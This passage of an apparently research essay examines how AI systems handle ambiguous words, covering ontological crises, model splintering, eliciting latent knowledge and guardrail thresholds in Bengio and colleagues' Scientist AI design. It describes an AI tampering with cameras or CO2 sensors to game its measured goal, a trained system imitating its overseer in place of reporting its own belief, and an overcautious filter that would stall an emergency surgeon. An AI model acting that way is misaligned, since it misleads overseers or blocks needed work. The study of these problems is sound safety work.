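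Lead is stiffer than nylon, but nylon yields at a higher stress. Together, these two facts explain all ten handbooks without supposing that any is wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect one shared representation of a claim to be the simplest explanation of the data. That is plausible for most claims, but here the same preference for simplicity favours splitting the variable in two. The system would have the information to do this, because each record includes its source.

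### A remainder that no measurement can remove

Suppose the system has learned that "harder" has split into three uses, and an engineer asks whether a new bearing alloy is harder than nylon. The system gives each use a weight, which is its probability that the use is the relevant one.

| Use of "harder" | Weight | Probability of "yes" before testing | After every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffer | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 |
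| Yields at a higher stress | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Wears away more slowly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

To get a single probability, the system multiplies each answer by its weight and adds the results:

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.605.

A laboratory then measures everything about the alloy that bears on the question. The alloy turns out to be stiffer than nylon and to wear more slowly, but it yields at a lower stress. The blend is now

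0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7.

More measurements can't change this number. They could only change the probabilities for the separate uses, and each of those is already 0 or 1. The weights depend on how people use "harder", which the laboratory wasn't studying. Once the physical facts are known, the blend is the total weight of the uses on which the answer is yes, so it stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever two uses with nonzero weight disagree.

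A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is *p*(1 − *p*). Knowing everything about the alloy lowers it from 0.239 to 0.210, which removes only about an eighth of the apparent uncertainty.

Physical evidence can change the weights. For instance, if wear tests gave erratic results on this alloy, that use would fail Haueis's reliability test and the system could drop it, but the other two uses would still conflict.

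What the 0.7 means depends on whether the engineer has a particular use of "harder" in mind. If she does, it is the probability that what she means is true, and she can settle the matter by saying which use she intended. If she has never thought about the difference, the 0.7 may not be the probability of anything, unless "harder" has a fixed meaning that nobody knows.

Nobody could check such numbers against results, either. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. But nothing that happens later would count as a yes or a no to a question like the engineer's. The system would still present both kinds of question in the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe a classifier that returns "True" for probabilities near 1, "False" for those near 0 and "Unknown" for the rest. It could return "Unknown" both for rain in Montreal in 2030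 and for the alloy, although waiting will settle only the question about rain.

### Changed ontologies, splintering and latent knowledge

AI-safety researchers first encountered a version of this problem in work on agents' goals. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagined an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and which defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer be well defined.

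De Blanc proposed translating the goal by finding a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The map should let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, his program matched the two new ends with the old ends, so the goal carried over as hoped. But the new middle square corresponded to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third square with probability 0.496.

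The 0.503 resembles the engineer's 0.7, though De Blanc doesn't discuss unsettled words. An agent on the middle square can know exactly where it is, and looking more carefully won't tell it whether it is "really" on the second square. If its goal had been to stand on the second square, it would have counted the middle square as about half a success. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

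The researcher Stuart Armstrong later used the term *model splintering* for what happens to a concept when conditions change so much that its old definition no longer works. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, illustrates this with "death". Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which nearly always came with permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, so a police robot using the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients.

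This is close to Wilson's account, since in both a word splits when properties that used to occur together no longer do. Franklin and colleagues want AI systems to extend a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. This approach worked fairly well for "death", because most of what people cared about depended on the brain. It gives less guidance when two extensions preserve equally much, as when Edwin has to decide whether an aeroplane is an "ave". Franklin and colleagues note that parliaments and dictionary-makers constantly deal with such cases. This suggests that extending a concept sometimes takes a decision by people with the authority to make it, and an AI system can't replace that decision with a better estimate.

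Researchers have also studied how to get a system to report information it holds internally. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined someone using a model that predicts camera footage to search for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. The model's internal state may contain the information that the footage is false, but its predictions don't reveal it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the core difficulty is learning to translate between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

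Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a limit on rewarding a system for correct answers. In one of their examples, an engineer trains a system to judge whether code is correct, using only code that the engineer can judge perfectly. A system that reports its own best guess and one that predicts what the engineer would say both get full marks. Their answers differ only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer.

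The theorem shows only that this training can fail, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues consider the problem only partly solved in their design, because the Predictor might contain information that it can't express in statements.

However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers agree on which variables exist, and that each question unambiguously names one of them. They define an honest answer as the most likely value of that variable according to the system. They ask what would count as an honest answer if a question named a variable with no counterpart in the system's model. The engineer's question has the opposite problem: it has three counterparts, so even a perfectly honest system would still have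 to decide what to tell her.

### Six possible answers

Besides the blend, there are at least five things a system could return. None of the works above compares them. For the alloy they would look like this:

| Output | Before the tests | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 0.605 | 0.7 |
| One answer per use | 0.98, 0.05 and 0.5 | Yes, no and yes |
| Range | 0.05 to 0.98 | 0 to 1 |
| Restatement as a measurement | "Its yield stress is probably lower than nylon's" | "Its yield stress is lower than nylon's" |
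| Report about the word | "No use is settled here" | The same |
| Question to the asker | "Do you need it to be stiff, to resist dents or to last?" | The same |

**The blend** is easy for other software to use. It is also the right answer when a word has several uses and the only doubt is which one somebody meant, for example in a dead colleague's note that a part is "harder than nylon". But it hides what the engineer most needs to know. Before the tests, only the probability for wear was near 0.5, so she would have learned the most from a wear test. She can't see this from the blended 0.605, and the rise to 0.7 might encourage her to pay for more tests in the hope of reaching 1.

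**One answer per use** gives her all of this, but the system needs a list of the uses, and that list may be incomplete in an unexplored regime. Answers can also become very long, since a sentence with three such words, each with three uses, has 27 readings.

Bengio and colleagues could probably add this output without changing the Predictor. In their design, ordinary program code called the *scaffold* controls which questions go to the Predictor and how the results are used. The scaffold could query the Predictor about the alloy three times, each time with a different meaning of "harder" stated in the context. The design also includes an Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that bear on a question, and these could include statements about what a word means. As early as 2025, they wanted the system to estimate the probability of an interpretation as well as an answer.

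A range shows the engineer that the uses disagree, but it gets wider as the evidence improves. Once the laboratory knows everything about the alloy, the range runs from 0 to 1, which looks the same as knowing nothing. A rare use also affects the range as much as a common one.

**A question restated as a measurement** has a definite answer that anyone can check. Franklin and colleagues hold that concepts splinter unless people can formalize them with numbers or mathematics. The formula doesn't splinter, but the quantity may stop being a good guide to what people wanted from it. In their own example, an AI system given the job of lowering the carbon dioxide concentration recorded by a network of sensors succeeds by interfering with the sensors. Restating the engineer's question in terms of yield stress also means choosing a use of "hardness" on her behalf, and she may have been worried about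 wear.

**A report that no use is settled** can stop a pointless search for evidence, but it leaves out everything the laboratory found and is easy to overuse. It would have been wrong for the temperature of Wedgwood's kilns, and a check like Chang's helps to avoid that mistake. The report is also unnecessary when all the uses give the same answer. For example, steel is harder than butter under every use of "harder", so the blend is 1 whatever the weights are.

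A helpful colleague would probably **ask the user what they mean by the word**. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that people understand each other by relying on a common ground, the part of their models of the world that they share, and that an AI system needs an explicit model of the common ground with its user. With such a model, the system could tell that someone who designs bearings is unlikely to be asking about stiffness. But asking takes time, the user may not know the answer, and an automatic process may have nobody to ask.

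The system should probably first check whether the word's different uses lead to the same answer. If they do, it can answer plainly. Otherwise, it can give the separate answers and ask what the person needs. It should blend the answers only on request, and include the weights used.

### When a filter needs one number

A guardrail has to either allow an action or block it, so it can't give three answers. In Bengio and colleagues' version, the designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language. The guardrail then calculates the event's log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], first assuming the system releases an output and then assuming it withholds it. If the first value exceeds the second by at least a threshold α, the system withholds the output.

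They discuss a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose "harm" has three uses in judging the chatbot's replies: physical injury (weight 0.5), a diagnosable illness (0.3) and growing dependence on the chatbot (0.2). Without a certain reply, the probability of harm is 1 percent on each use. The reply raises the probability of dependence to 4 percent and leaves the other two unchanged. Let α be 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds.

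| | Probability of harm with the reply | Odds multiplied by | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 1.6% | 1.6 | 0.48 | Release |
| "Harm" as dependence | 4% | 4.1 | 1.42 | Withhold |

Bengio and colleagues expect a dangerous reading of a statement to make the filter more likely to withhold. Here it does, but not by enough. The error also doesn't average out over a long conversation, because the filter discounts dependence in the same way every time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases can add up to a larger risk.

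The filter could instead use the reading with the greatest risk, the upper end of the range. This is safer in the chatbot's case, but it would make a surgical assistant's filter block every heart transplant, because on the old definition of "death" the operation kills the patient. Designers could tell the filter to ignore uses with a weight below 5 percent, but then a use with a weight of 4 percent would have no influence, however bad the outcome. The weights would now decide what the system does, though they barely mattered to the engineer once she had separate answers.

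Designers could also restate the harm as a measurement, for example by replacing "death" with the permanent loss of all brain function. The filter then has one number again, and this is probably the best solution for "death". Restating "harm" in general as a measurement is much harder. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compared specifying acceptable behaviour to writing laws without loopholes, and an agent that is good at planning may find the cases a definition leaves out.

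Withholding an output whenever a word has no settled use works only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and say that other situations need a separate analysis. For example, a filter that stops an emergency surgeon from proceeding while the meaning of "harm" is in doubt endangers the patient.

The filter could also apply the threshold separately to each use. It would allow an action that is acceptable under every use, block one that is unacceptable under every use, and refer the decision to a person when the uses give different results. Bengio and colleagues don't propose this rule. It would send the chatbot's reply to a reviewer, which seems right, but it would also send every heart transplant to one until someone removed the outdated use. The rule therefore works only if people keep the list of uses up to date and can handle the number of cases referred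 to them.

### Whether a better physical model would make the words unnecessary

One could reply that all these difficulties come from asking about words. A system with a good enough model of the alloy could predict how far it bends, when it dents and how fast it wears. The engineer would then have everything she needs, without anyone having to decide whether the alloy is "harder" than nylon.

This reply is right about many practical questions. If she asks whether the bearing will last a year under a given load, the system can predict that directly, without using the word "hard". A better model also helps by showing that two uses differ, which people may not have noticed.

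But people would still ask most of their questions in words, and someone or something would have to connect those words to the model, as with "brittle" and the simulated steel rail. The Scientist AI would depend on words more than most systems. Its variables correspond to statements, its data consist largely of what people have said, and its designers describe the harm it should prevent in ordinary language.

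A real system would also have to simplify. Bengio and colleagues expect overlapping theories, such as those of physics and chemistry, to coexist within one model because data and computing power are limited. If Wilson is right about variable reduction, the quantities in such a model will work well only in certain regimes. The same problem could then arise in the system's own vocabulary, for instance if it used one variable for "surface speed" both in the thin layer of air next to a wing and outside it. This is a conjecture about systems nobody has built yet, and the experiments on today's networks don't settle it.

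A better world model helps least with words like "harm" and "death". An engineer can replace "hard" with a yield stress because she knows what the bearing has to do. To replace "harm" with a measurement, the designers of a filter would first have to decide whether a patient who can no longer manage without a chatbot has been harmed. They would have to decide this even if their model predicted the patient's behaviour perfectly.
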